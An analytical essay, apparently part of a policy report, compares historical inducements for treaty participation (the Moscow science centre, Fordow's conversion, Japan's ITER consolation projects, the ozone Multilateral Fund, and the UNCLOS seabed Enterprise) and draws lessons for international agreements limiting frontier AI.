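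Russia no longer needed the money. By 2011 it held almost $500 billion in currency reserves, about ten thousand times what the centre spent in an average year. Sergei Kislyak, Russia's ambassador in Washington, had negotiated the centre's creation and now said that its "mission has been accomplished". He was partly right, since most of the Soviet-era scientists had retired or died. The Ministry of Atomic Energy, which had coordinated Russia's part in the centre, had become Rosatom, a state company that sold reactors abroad in competition with firms from the donor countries.

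Pride also made the money less welcome. The Moscow Times describes a government that increasingly saw foreign aid as an embarrassing reminder of its dependence in the 1990s. In the terms of the participation condition, V had shrunk to almost nothing while L had grown. The grants had arrived, unlike the American reactors promised to Egypt, so disappointment over undelivered aid doesn't explain the withdrawal.

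Russian officials also worried about military and commercial espionage. Ryan said that both Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) and the American FBI had long feared that scientists working together on peaceful projects would let secrets slip, but that the Russians rated the risk higher. The centre's safeguards increased this worry because they required information and access that would also be useful to a spy. Donors needed a scientist's career history and a visit to the laboratory to check that the scientist was a weapons expert and was working on vaccines. The Russian government refused to provide résumés, and after the decree it required Rosatom's export committee to clear projects that had funding but had not yet started.

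It is difficult to say whether money, pride or secrecy mattered most, because by 2010 all three gave Russia reason to leave. Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, the other recipients, all promised that December to let the centre's projects on their territory continue. They were poorer than Russia and had no nuclear arsenal to hide, so their choice fits both the financial and the security explanation. The security concern has outlasted the centre. Since March 2026 Russian scientists have needed permission from the science ministry and the FSB to join research projects with foreigners, under a decree that Russian Life's *Research under Surveillance* (2025) describes.

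### When researchers can sway a government

Tens of thousands of Russian scientists had benefited from the centre, but they couldn't save it. Lisa Bergstrom, in WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, attributes this to their loss of political influence. In 1986 half of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had trained and worked as scientists or engineers. By 2010 veterans of the security services and wealthy businessmen had influence with the government. The Russian Academy of Sciences could have replaced Rosatom as coordinator, but it showed little interest and lacked access to the sensitive sites.

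An institution may therefore win over researchers without winning over their government. The centre was designed only to win over researchers. It paid individuals to take up civilian work and did not ask Russia to give up any weapons research in return. Even on the most generous reading, Ball and Gerber's results concern whether a scientist would move to Iran, not whether Russia would accept a limit.

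Soviet scientists had once done much more. Leading physicists helped persuade their government to support the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group set up seismic stations near test sites in both countries to show that each side could detect the other's explosions. This work answered a question that a government had to settle before it could sign a test ban. Soviet leaders depended on these scientists for weapons and prestige, and a few could speak to them directly. Scientists without such access can appeal to the public, as American physicists did against President Reagan's missile defence plan, but Russian scientists had little experience of this and were under strong pressure to keep quiet.

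Scientists can also use their influence to oppose limits. Those whose budgets depend on a dangerous technology have a reason to defend it. Viktor Mikhailov, the first head of Russia's post-Soviet atomic ministry, was a nuclear scientist who lobbied for more testing and called his memoir *I Am a Hawk*.

This matters for frontier AI because the researchers a shared institution would recruit are in a very different financial position. The Moscow centre could attract a physicist with $21 a day because the physicist's employer had stopped paying. Suppose a company pays a leading AI researcher $1 million a year in a country where the average wage is $60,000. If a centre offered five times the average wage, as the Moscow centre did, the researcher would have to take a 70 per cent pay cut to join. Some might accept for the sake of safety research, freedom to publish or computing time on problems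 that companies neglect. The Russian institute leaders valued recognition as well as cash, so these attractions are real, but they would probably draw only a minority of researchers.

Researchers in countries with no frontier programme are more like the physicists, since many have modest pay and very little compute. A shared institution could win them over cheaply, but their governments need the least persuading. In the leading states, companies and ministries compete for a small number of top researchers, who may have more influence than Russian physicists had in 2010. Many of those researchers also earn their living from the systems a risk agreement would restrict, and some would probably use their influence as Mikhailov did.

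## Research centres as consolation prizes: Fordow in Iran and fusion in Japan

The Moscow centre paid individual scientists to change what they worked on. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran similarly agreed to turn a whole uranium enrichment plant, Fordow, into an international research centre. In 2005, Japan had accepted a set of research facilities when it gave up its bid to host ITER, the world's largest fusion experiment. Japan got most of what Europe had promised it. Iran resumed enriching uranium at Fordow, and the United States bombed the plant in June 2025.

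### How the centre broke a deadlock

Iran built Fordow about 80 metres under a mountain near Qom and told the IAEA about it only in September 2009. The plant had room for 2,976 centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Power stations usually need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs about 90 per cent. Fordow opened in December 2011 and enriched uranium to as much as 20 per cent. According to NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*, the plant was too small to make reactor fuel on an industrial scale, and American analysts suspected that Iran had meant it for weapons.

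*The JCPOA and the Role of Scientists* (Khlopkov, 2025) describes how disagreement over Fordow could have blocked the whole nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran had invested so much in the plant that it could hardly accept losing it. Western governments would not allow any enrichment there because the plant, built inside a mountain, was better protected from air strikes than Iran's main plant at Natanz. They also refused to let Iran keep Fordow as a laboratory for testing better centrifuges.

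The solution came from Zelenogorsk in Siberia, where a Russian plant had enriched uranium in centrifuges since 1964 and had also made stable isotopes since 1971. These are non-radioactive forms of elements such as zinc and xenon, and some are used in nuclear medicine. If Fordow made them too, Iran could keep centrifuges spinning inside the mountain without enriching uranium. Khlopkov directs a Russian institute and may be inclined to stress Russia's contribution, but the deal did name Russia as Iran's partner for this work.

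### What Iran gave up and what it was offered

*Annex I*, published by the European Union's foreign service (EEAS), sets out the deal's nuclear terms. For 15 years Iran would not enrich uranium at Fordow or keep nuclear material there. It could leave 1,044 centrifuges in place, of which 348 would make stable isotopes and the rest would eventually stand idle. Inspectors could visit every day.

The annex is much less exact about the research centre. Fordow would become a "nuclear, physics and technology centre", and the parties would encourage joint work with foreign scientists on topics they had yet to settle. The section on Fordow contains no budget, deadline or list of laboratories. Only the isotope project had a named partner, Russia, which still had to work out the arrangements with Iran. The two countries expected to run the project as a business, and Khlopkov says production was expected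 to begin several years after the first consultations.

The same annex is more specific about the help Iran would get with a reactor at Arak. Iran had to redesign the reactor to produce very little plutonium, but would own it and manage the project. The other governments promised to help with equipment, fuel and safety licensing, and to sign, before the deal took effect, a document setting out their responsibilities. The negotiators therefore knew how to write a detailed promise of help, but did not write one for Fordow.

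By 16 January 2016 Iran had stopped enriching uranium at Fordow, removed the nuclear material, cut the number of centrifuges to 1,044 and disconnected two groups of them from the uranium supply so that they could be adapted to produce isotopes. Iran was responsible for all of these steps, and only the last helped prepare for the isotope centre. In April a Russian envoy told TASS, Russia's state news agency, that the centre would take about two years.

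### Why so little was built

Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2019) found in *Conversion of Fordow* that Iran had converted little beyond the isotope work that the deal explicitly required, and that the wording was ambiguous about what Fordow was supposed to become. For example, according to the Jerusalem Post's report on the full study, Iran had no clear date for finishing the conversion, and it was uncertain whether the obligation covered the buildings above ground. Iran had meanwhile been improving its ability to build centrifuges in those buildings, a few kilometres from the tunnels.

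Albright and colleagues treat this mainly as Iran exploiting a loophole. But Iran needed foreign scientists to collaborate with, and apart from some fusion projects, they were slow to come. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic agency, wanted them to come. He said he had more than 15,000 nuclear scientists and engineers to think of and did not want them to feel their jobs were disappearing. Because the promise was vague, both sides could do less than they might have, and the evidence doesn't show which side was more to blame.

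President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, about when the isotope centre was due to open. Iran responded by breaching the limits from 2019, and one of its early steps was to restart enrichment at Fordow (Arms Control Association, 2024). That December TVEL, the Russian state company working on the isotopes, suspended the project. Its technical reason was that traces of uranium gas in the room would make the isotopes unfit for medical use (World Nuclear News, *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran*). The United States had just cancelled the sanctions waiver that let foreign companies work at Fordow (Isachenkov, 2019, *Russia Suspends Project With Iran Due to Uranium Enrichment*), so TVEL also had a commercial reason to leave.

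Crisis Group quotes Iran's atomic agency as replying that it could make the isotopes alone but that, "politically speaking", it would be better if the Russians stayed. Iran evidently valued a foreign partner at Fordow for more than its engineering. The following July, Iran's ambassador in Moscow said the conditions for resuming the work did not yet exist, according to Interfax's *Iranian ambassador notes absence of conditions to resume stable isotope work*.

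By May 2025 Fordow had sixteen groups of centrifuges, thirteen of them running. Six of the groups used the old model, as many as the deal had left in place. Fordow and Natanz had together produced about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The following month the United States dropped twelve of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow. Satellite images from November 2025 showed the tunnel entrances still filled with soil and almost no activity, according to *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso). A year after the bombing, Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

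The unfinished centre probably did not cause Iran to resume enrichment at Fordow. Iran had kept enrichment out of the site for more than three years while the centre barely existed, and resumed only after American sanctions had returned. This suggests that sanctions relief kept Iran to the limit. A finished physics laboratory with a few dozen foreign visitors would hardly have made up for lost oil sales.

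### The enrichment consortium of 2025

On 31 May 2025, shortly before the bombing, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a proposal to join another shared institution, a consortium that would enrich uranium for civilian use throughout the region. Its members might include the United States, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Turkey, and the IAEA would monitor it.

Under the terms listed in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Iran could go on enriching above ground for a time, to about the level that power reactors need, but its underground plants would have to stop. It could not build new enrichment plants, would have to halt research on centrifuges, and would get sanctions relief only after it "demonstrates real commitment". *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) reports that the United States would also help Iran get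 power reactors, but it describes a harsher final stage, in which Iran would have to stop all enrichment in the country once it began to receive any of the benefits.

The location of the consortium's plant was decisive. The United States wanted it outside Iran. A senior Iranian official told reporters that a consortium inside the country might be worth considering but that one outside was "certainly doomed to fail", according to Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025). Fuel from a plant in Oman or Saudi Arabia would work just as well in a reactor, but other governments could cut off the supply, and Iran would lose both its ability to make fuel and its option of making a bomb.

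Omani and Saudi officials discussed putting the enrichment plant on an island in the Persian Gulf. This would have let Iran say it was still enriching uranium and the United States say the work wasn't happening on Iranian soil. Iranian negotiators planned to ask for Kish or Qeshm, which belong to Iran. *Island vibes?* (Sinaiee, 2025) describes another version, in which Oman would host the plant and Iran would operate it. When an Israeli newspaper suggested one of three islands that Iran controls but the Emirates claim, Iranians on social media objected that putting the plant there would weaken Iran's title to the islands.

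Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal on 4 June. In the Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Imam Khameneis speech on the anniversary of Imam Khomeinis demise* (2025), he called it completely contrary to the national spirit of "We Can". He argued that a hundred power stations would be useless if Iran depended on the United States for fuel. He also recalled an earlier plan to swap some of Iran's uranium for reactor fuel and blamed the other side for never delivering the fuel. An estimate of p, Iran's belief that an offering state will deliver, should use his version of these events, though the other side would no doubt tell it differently.

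In 2014 Iran's negotiators were already saying that they could not surrender their centrifuges after enduring sanctions and the assassination of scientists to get them (Washington Post, 2014). One Iranian official told Fassihi and colleagues in 2025 that shutting the main plants would be humiliating. Another feared that top scientists would emigrate if they had to sit idle until the consortium was ready.

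Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, before the United States and Iran could negotiate further. The consortium hardly features in what is known of their later talks. In April 2026 they were discussing a deal in which Iran would receive $20 billion in cash for its uranium, pause enrichment and keep research reactors for medical isotopes, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that in June Trump signed an initial agreement that let Iran sell its oil freely and called on it to dilute its most enriched uranium. By November mediators were proposing to let Iran enrich at home to 3.67 per cent, the 2015 ceiling, according to Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026). That report may be wrong, because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was repeating a Saudi channel's anonymous sources. These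 later offers relied mainly on money and permission to enrich, and research played a minor role.

### What Japan got for losing ITER

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can release much more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. By the end of 2003 its six partners had to choose between two sites, Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. China and Russia supported the European Union's candidate, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan's. Neither side gave way for 18 months, until Japan accepted Cadarache on 28 June 2005.

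Weeks earlier, European and Japanese negotiators had settled what the host and the "non-host" would each receive, before formally deciding who would host. The host would pay half the construction cost and every other partner a tenth. The non-host would get about a fifth of the staff posts and a fifth of the industrial contracts, twice its share of the cost. It could also nominate the first director-general, and the host would support its candidate. The host would also pay half the cost of the Broader Approach, a group of fusion projects on the non-host's territory.

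Japan and Euratom turned this last promise into a treaty in February 2007. Each agreed to contribute about €340 million at 2005 prices, with much of Europe's share coming as equipment. The largest project was JT-60SA, a fusion machine at Naka, north-east of Tokyo. It produced its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in October 2023. That was years late, partly because of an electrical fault in 2021. Rokkasho got a research centre with a supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2016, and a prototype accelerator for a plant that would test materials for future reactors. The treaty covered only the plant's design and prototype, and Europe has since chosen Spain for a full facility.

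Kaname Ikeda, a Japanese official, became ITER's first director-general. But Japan has never come close to filling the fifth of the posts it was entitled to, and its nationals have usually made up only a few per cent of the staff. Japanese engineers apparently valued jobs in Provence less than Japan's negotiators had expected.

Not hosting ITER also saved Japan money. Hosting would have raised its share of the construction cost from 10 to 50 per cent. With the total then estimated at about €4.6 billion, the difference was some €1.8 billion, more than five times what Europe put into the Broader Approach. Japan lost the local spending and prestige that would have come with the reactor, but ITER's costs later rose enormously. In 2024 its managers announced that research would not begin until 2034, about a decade after Japan's consolation prize started working.

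Japan faced no security limits. It remained a full partner in ITER, with access to the results, and could still pursue any fusion research it liked. Its acceptance of a consolation prize is therefore weak evidence of whether a state would stop doing something in exchange for a research centre.

### What makes a substitute acceptable

The three offers differed in several ways that could explain why Japan was content and Iran was not.

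| | Broader Approach | Fordow centre | Enrichment consortium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Served the same purpose as what the state gave up? | Largely: it is fusion research | Hardly: isotopes replaced enriched uranium | Partly: fuel, but without independence |
| Funded in advance? | Yes, about €680 million | No budget, planned as a business | No funding reported |
| Who would control it? | Japan and Europe, on Japanese soil | Iran, with Russia as partner for the isotopes | Several states, perhaps outside Iran |
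| Did the recipient help to choose it? | Yes | Partly, in negotiations | Disputed |

The most important difference was probably whether the research centre served the same purpose as the project it replaced. Japanese physicists who had hoped to work on a fusion reactor at Rokkasho could work on a smaller one at Naka. But Iranian generals who valued Fordow because bombs might not reach it had no use for zinc isotopes. The centrifuges that the deal left in the mountain still served their purpose, and Iran resumed enriching uranium with them in 2019.

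Committing money in advance affects whether a promised research centre is delivered more than whether the offer is accepted, since Iran accepted the Fordow centre without any such commitment. But a budget fixed by treaty made it much harder for Europe to drop its promise to Japan after winning the ITER site, and JT-60SA survived years of delay. No government had agreed to pay for a laboratory at Fordow, so none had to explain why it had not done so.

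Arak is a useful check on how much control matters, because it involved the same government and the same deal. Iran owned and managed that project and had foreign commitments in writing, but it never got a finished reactor. Control and detailed promises weren't enough once the main bargain had collapsed. The consortium shows that losing control can be enough to make an offer fail, at least where the recipient expects the other owners to use their power against it.

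The effect of helping to choose the arrangement is harder to judge. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) credited the consortium idea to Oman. Three days later, Axios cited a New York Times report that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had proposed it. If he did, proposing the consortium gave Iran little reason to accept a version with the plant abroad. Japan helped to write the actual terms, at a time when it could in principle have become either the host or the non-host.

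Three cases can't properly separate these explanations, particularly when Japan was dealing with a friendly Europe and Iran with a government that had already left one agreement. But they do show why a good substitute is harder to offer in exchange for limits on frontier AI. Europe could give Japan a real substitute because fusion research threatened nobody. If a government gives up a national programme to train frontier models, the closest substitute is a share in training them somewhere else, which spreads the knowledge the agreement is meant to restrict. A centre for medical or weather AI is much safer to offer, but an ambitious government is much more likely to see it as a poor substitute, like the isotope work at Fordow.

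### Saving face and supplying a reason

A substitute can help a government to sign even if it does not replace the original. In the participation condition, a reason to agree adds to V, the value of the offer. Saving face reduces L, the loss from accepting the limits, because a leader who converts a famous plant looks less defeated than one who closes it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government values sanctions relief at 90, after allowing for the chance of being cheated, and puts its loss from accepting the limits at 95, including 10 for humiliation. It refuses. If calling the plant a research centre reduces the humiliation to 3, the total loss falls to 88 and the government signs, even if nobody ever does any research there. But if the sanctions return, the 90 disappears and the government has every reason to leave. The 7-point reduction changed its decision only because the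 gain and the loss were nearly equal, and it is too small to make up for losing the sanctions relief.

Fordow fits this pattern well. The centre removed an obstacle to a deal that Iran wanted for other reasons, and Khlopkov's account doesn't show that it did more than that. The Broader Approach gave Japanese ministers something to show voters after a lost bid, and it also gave Japanese physicists a machine they wanted.

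Saving face often depends on vagueness. The island plan, for example, let each side describe the same plant differently. The phrase "nuclear, physics and technology centre" probably also helped in 2015, because Iran could present Fordow as an advanced nuclear site while Western governments could say it was closed to enrichment. The vagueness caused problems later, when nobody could say exactly what anyone had promised to build.

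## Cash: the ozone fund and the accession of China and India

The strongest case for cash as an inducement is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members offered to pay developing countries the extra cost of giving those chemicals up. This was much more exact than the offer of a research centre at Fordow, which nobody ever priced. China and India had stayed out of the treaty before the members made their offer, and joined within two years of it.

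The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. The original treaty gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten extra years to meet the limits, and included a vague promise of technical help. It also required members to stop trading the chemicals with countries that had not joined.

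### What China and India wanted

China had twelve CFC factories in 1989 and India had four, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). The two countries still used only a small share of the world's CFCs, but they had 35 per cent of its population, and their demand was growing fast. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) cites an estimate that they would account for a third of world consumption by 2008.

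The Chinese and Indian governments argued that rich countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer and should pay to repair it. At a London conference in 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed an international fund, paid for entirely by industrialised countries, and wanted substitutes for CFCs free of charge. A Chinese environmental official admitted that China would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said the call for modernisation was "so irresistible" that China would go on producing the chemicals.

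India, which made its own CFCs, also feared depending on foreign companies for the replacements, some of which would themselves be phased out within decades. Indian critics called this "green imperialism". The government wanted the technology to make the replacements in India, but the companies that owned the patents were reluctant to hand it over.

In June 1990 the treaty's members met in London and created the Multilateral Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) puts it at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus up to $80 million more as other countries joined. The text doesn't name those countries, but they were almost certainly China and India, since the head of the UN Environment Programme told the meeting that two industrialising nations with over a third of the world's people needed incentives. Margaret Thatcher offered at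 least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers of ozone-depleting chemicals joined.

The Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. In June 1991 China announced that it would accede, and the members raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991). India joined in 1992.

### How the fund priced a factory conversion

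The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", which are what a country spends to comply beyond what it would have spent anyway. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year and fills each with 0.2 kilograms of a CFC that costs $2 a kilogram. The substitute costs $12 a kilogram, six times as much. DeSombre says many early substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. Switching adds $2 to the cost of each refrigerator, or $200,000 a year in total. The factory and its figures are invented, but the cost categories below come from the list that members adopted in London.

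| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| New equipment for filling and testing | $900,000 |
| Patents, designs and royalties | $150,000 |
| Retraining staff | $50,000 |
| Dearer refrigerant during a two-year transition | $400,000 |
| Minus a pump the factory was about to replace anyway | −$100,000 |
| Minus savings from more efficient equipment | −$100,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,300,000 |

The fund covers higher running costs only for a limited period, after which the factory or its customers must pay them. It can also pay for patents, which meant donors could meet part of India's demand for technology with money.

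Several bodies check the figures. The factory's government must approve the project, and an agency such as the World Bank prepares the proposal. The fund's secretariat then reviews it and can send it back. Under the 1990 rules, any project costing more than $500,000 also needed approval from the Executive Committee, which has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme the agencies had submitted, because they were confusing and overlapped.

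The fund can't commit money to the factory until donors have paid it in, and the committee decides how quickly to pay in each industry. The committee later also required any country that wanted money to close or convert a plant making one of the chemicals to show that its total consumption of that chemical was falling.

### Why governments could believe the offer

A ministry offered training has to guess what the trained engineers will be worth in ten years. The ozone fund addressed the cost side of the participation condition by adding up what joining would cost and offering to pay it. *Financing for Climate* (2024), from the G-24, a group of developing countries, credits the fund with paying nearly all of their net costs.

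The grace period also let recipients see whether donors paid before the recipients had to comply. The first limit on developing countries, a freeze on CFC consumption, took effect in July 1999. By then donors had contributed more than $847 million, and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. Egypt, by contrast, ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty before getting the reactors it expected, and it never got them.

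Donors weren't always reliable. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records a complaint that a great many countries had failed to pay their contributions. But the London amendment gave developing countries some protection. If one couldn't comply because the money or technology hadn't arrived, it could notify the other members, who then had to suspend any non-compliance case against it while they considered what to do.

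This clause mattered because a government promised only the exact cost of compliance loses money if it complies and the fund does not pay in full. Suppose compliance costs 100, the fund promises 100, and a government thinks the money is 80 per cent likely to arrive. The government expects to lose 20 if it must comply either way, but nothing if non-payment excuses it. The amendment came fairly close to the second arrangement, although the members kept the final decision.

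### Money, the trade ban and other causes

The grace period can't explain why China and India joined, because the treaty had offered it from the start. DeSombre, drawing on earlier work with Joanne Kauffman, makes much the same argument about the trade ban. The ban threatened countries that imported CFCs, but China and India could make their own and might have formed a trading bloc with other countries outside the treaty. On this account, only the fund persuaded them to join.

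The economist Scott Barrett gives the ban more weight. In Pfluger's summary, Barrett argues that payments will probably work only alongside an effective threat such as trade sanctions. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that Barrett applied the same reasoning to coal in India. Rich countries could have offered to pay the extra cost of cleaner energy, but they would also have needed a way to punish a refusal.

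The two views are compatible. For nearly three years the treaty had a trade ban but no fund, and China and India, the two big producers, stayed out. It never had a fund without a ban, so nobody can say whether money alone would have been enough. The early years are also an imperfect test of the ban, because it came into force in stages. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from outsiders in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, with restrictions on products such as refrigerators to follow. India joined shortly before the export ban began. By then China was joining too, so India would have had no large partner outside the treaty.

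The ban probably mattered more for countries that bought their CFCs abroad. About twenty developing countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Thailand, had joined before the London meeting set up the fund. Some may have expected the money, since governments had been discussing it for more than a year. But most had contributed little to ozone depletion and had ten years before any limit applied, so they gave up little by joining.

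Substitutes also helped, though they were not cheap at first. The American company DuPont had stopped looking for most of them around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when it expected international limits. In 1988, companies announced competitively priced replacements for some uses. Without substitutes, the factories would have had nothing to convert to. But a small Chinese foam maker that sold only at home had no reason to pay more for a new chemical, and Pfluger finds that the fund's money was decisive for such businesses. Chinese refrigerator exporters also worried about losing foreign customers.

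China gained prestige by leading the negotiations over the fund, and its environmental agency gained authority by running the projects. India's government saw no such advantage and faced a vocal minority suspicious of Northern money. It helped that the fund treated payment as compensation for a problem that rich countries had caused, because a government can accept compensation without admitting that it is second-rate. Giving recipients half the seats on the fund's committee also helped.

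### Paying for factories that should not exist

Countries could also exploit the fund. A developing country could legally expand its CFC production during the grace period and expect the fund to pay for converting the new factories later. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one plant that made halons, a group of fire-extinguishing chemicals, while building others. By 1999 China made 90 per cent of the world's halons. That year Malaysia said it would have to delay its CFC phase-out unless it got more money.

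The committee responded by refusing to pay for plants built after August 1995 and requiring total consumption to fall. These rules limited the abuse, but the need for them shows that an offer to pay countries to stop an activity can encourage a country to start it. DeSombre worried in 2000 that the biggest producers might use their larger capacity to demand ever more. Developing countries did eventually phase out CFCs, although emissions of one banned CFC rose again in eastern China in the 2010s.

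### Training and the national ozone offices

The fund paid for a little training from the beginning. The secretariat's provisional budget for 1991 set aside about $1.5 million for training courses and workshops, less than 3 per cent of what donors had pledged for that year. It also included $2 million for studies of what each country needed. Kelly's evaluation for the World Bank, *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2004), traces the fund's creation to developing countries' dissatisfaction with a treaty that had no means of helping them comply. China and India had asked for money and technology, and there is no sign that the training changed either government's mind.

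After China and India joined, a shortage of administrators became a serious obstacle. Two-thirds of India's users of the chemicals were small or informal businesses scattered across the country, and the government didn't know how to find them. Many other countries couldn't report how much they consumed, so nobody could calculate their limits. In 1994 the members decided that a country would lose its special treatment if it hadn't reported its baseline consumption within a year of the committee accepting its national plan.

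The fund therefore also paid for national ozone units, the small government offices that manage each country's phase-out. The Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012) counts them in 143 countries and says that most members reached most of their targets well ahead of schedule. In China, the environmental agency used the fund's money and technical training to become an important regulator of several industries.

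These offices plausibly helped, because a government can't apply for a conversion grant or enforce an import limit without knowing who uses the chemical. But the same countries received offices, training and conversion money, so their good record doesn't show how much each contributed. The Secretariat also has an interest in presenting the treaty as a success. Training seems to have helped governments comply with a treaty that money had persuaded them to join.

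### The fund in 2026

The fund reports that it has given $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries. Since 2016 it has also helped them cut hydrofluorocarbons under a further agreement, the Kigali Amendment. These chemicals replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets.

On 7 November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Of this, $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. The previous package, which members agreed on in 2023, was just under $1 billion. Before the 2026 meeting, the treaty's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The new sum is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate, though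 the Secretariat calls it adequate. Recipients may now have more reason to doubt the next promise than they did in 1999.

### Pricing restraint in frontier AI

The London amendment describes the money needed to protect the ozone layer as "predictable". The cost could be predicted because a factory that switched to substitute chemicals still made refrigerators. Pfluger argues that the treaty is a poor template even for other environmental problems, since it mostly replaced one group of chemicals with another and consumers hardly noticed. A state that gives up frontier AI has no slightly more expensive substitute to switch to, and nobody knows the value of what it would be giving up.

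Suppose a government says that its national AI company has a 5 per cent chance of becoming worth $400 billion, and asks for $20 billion to stop. The donors think the chance is 1 per cent and offer $4 billion. No auditor can settle the disagreement, because under a ban nobody would find out what the company would have been worth. The $16 billion gap is about 23 times the ozone fund's entire budget for the next three years. The government also has a strong incentive to exaggerate, and may do so without realising it.

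An AI fund could audit the part of a country's loss that is documented by invoices, such as spending on chips and half-built data centres. The ozone fund's list of costs already included retiring a plant early. But if such costs make up $300 million of the $2 billion a year that the hypothetical middle power would lose by joining, paying all of them still leaves $1.7 billion a year in forgone profits, security and standing. The fund would also need an early cut-off date, or governments might build data centres to be paid for closing them.

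Incremental-cost payment would suit states with no frontier programme much better than states with frontier ambitions. Most of their spending on a risk agreement would go on registering chips, reporting large training runs and receiving inspectors, and a fund could estimate all of these costs. It could also pay for an office to do the work, as the ozone fund did. For states with frontier ambitions, donors could avoid forecasting AI's profits by promising a share of any income from AI. Negotiators had already tried this approach for deep-seabed mining.

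## Revenue shares and a joint enterprise: the law of the seabed

Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover large parts of the Pacific floor. In the 1970s mining companies expected to start collecting them within a few years, though nobody knew how much the mining would earn. Developing countries asked for a percentage of the proceeds and for a mining company that all states would own together. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea promised both. More than forty years later, those countries have received some training, most of it short, but nothing from commercial mining.

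### What Part XI promised

Part XI of the Convention covers the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. It calls this seabed and its minerals the "common heritage of mankind" and forbids states from claiming them. A company that wants to mine there needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority, a body in Jamaica to which every party to the Convention belongs. Each member has one vote in the Authority's Assembly.

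The Authority would also do its own mining through a company called the Enterprise, which would get sites from private applicants. Each applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. An applicant who made one half worse risked being left with it. The Enterprise could also see the applicant's survey data for the reserved half, so it would not have to pay for prospecting there.

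The Enterprise would also need machinery and know-how. If it couldn't buy these on the open market, a contractor had to supply its own technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms", and arbitrators would settle disputes about the offer. If somebody else owned the technology, the contractor had to get the owner's written promise to license it to the Enterprise, or stop using it. The duty to supply technology would last until the Enterprise had been producing for ten years. Contractors also had to train people from developing countries and include them in the work.

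A contractor could choose between two ways of paying the Authority. One was a revenue share of 5 per cent of the market value of the metals for ten years and 12 per cent after that. The other combined a smaller revenue share, 2 per cent at first and normally 4 per cent later, with between 35 and 70 per cent of the profit from mining. The profit share rose with the return on the investment.

Suppose a new mine sells $500 million of metal a year and makes a profit of $80 million on an investment of $1 billion. It pays $25 million under the first method. Under the second, it pays $10 million plus 35 per cent of the profit, for a total of $38 million. If a fall in metal prices cuts sales to $400 million and wipes out the profit, the mine pays $20 million under the first method and only $8 million under the second. Profit is also much harder to define than sales. The rules for the second method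 take sixteen sub-paragraphs, largely about what counts as income or cost, while those for the first take two.

Part XI also capped nickel production from the seabed, to protect countries with mines on land, and reserved 38,000 tonnes a year of the permitted output for the Enterprise.

### Why developing countries wanted to own the mine

The United Nations describes the Convention as an attempt at a "just and equitable international economic order" for the oceans. Many of the countries asking for this had been colonies a generation earlier, and foreign companies still ran much of their mining. With only a royalty, foreign companies would have run the mining at sea as well. The Enterprise would give these countries engineers who had mined the seabed and a say in how the business operated. They would also learn what mining really cost, which would help them check the profits declared by companies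 that owed them a share.

Common ownership also changed what the payments meant, much as treating the ozone payments as compensation did. If the seabed belongs to everyone, a poor country that receives part of the income is being paid as an owner.

For developing countries that cared about seabed mining, the Enterprise was the main prize. No developing country had a seabed mine to give up, and hardly any could have built one alone. For Iran, by contrast, the isotope centre at Fordow was a substitute for something better.

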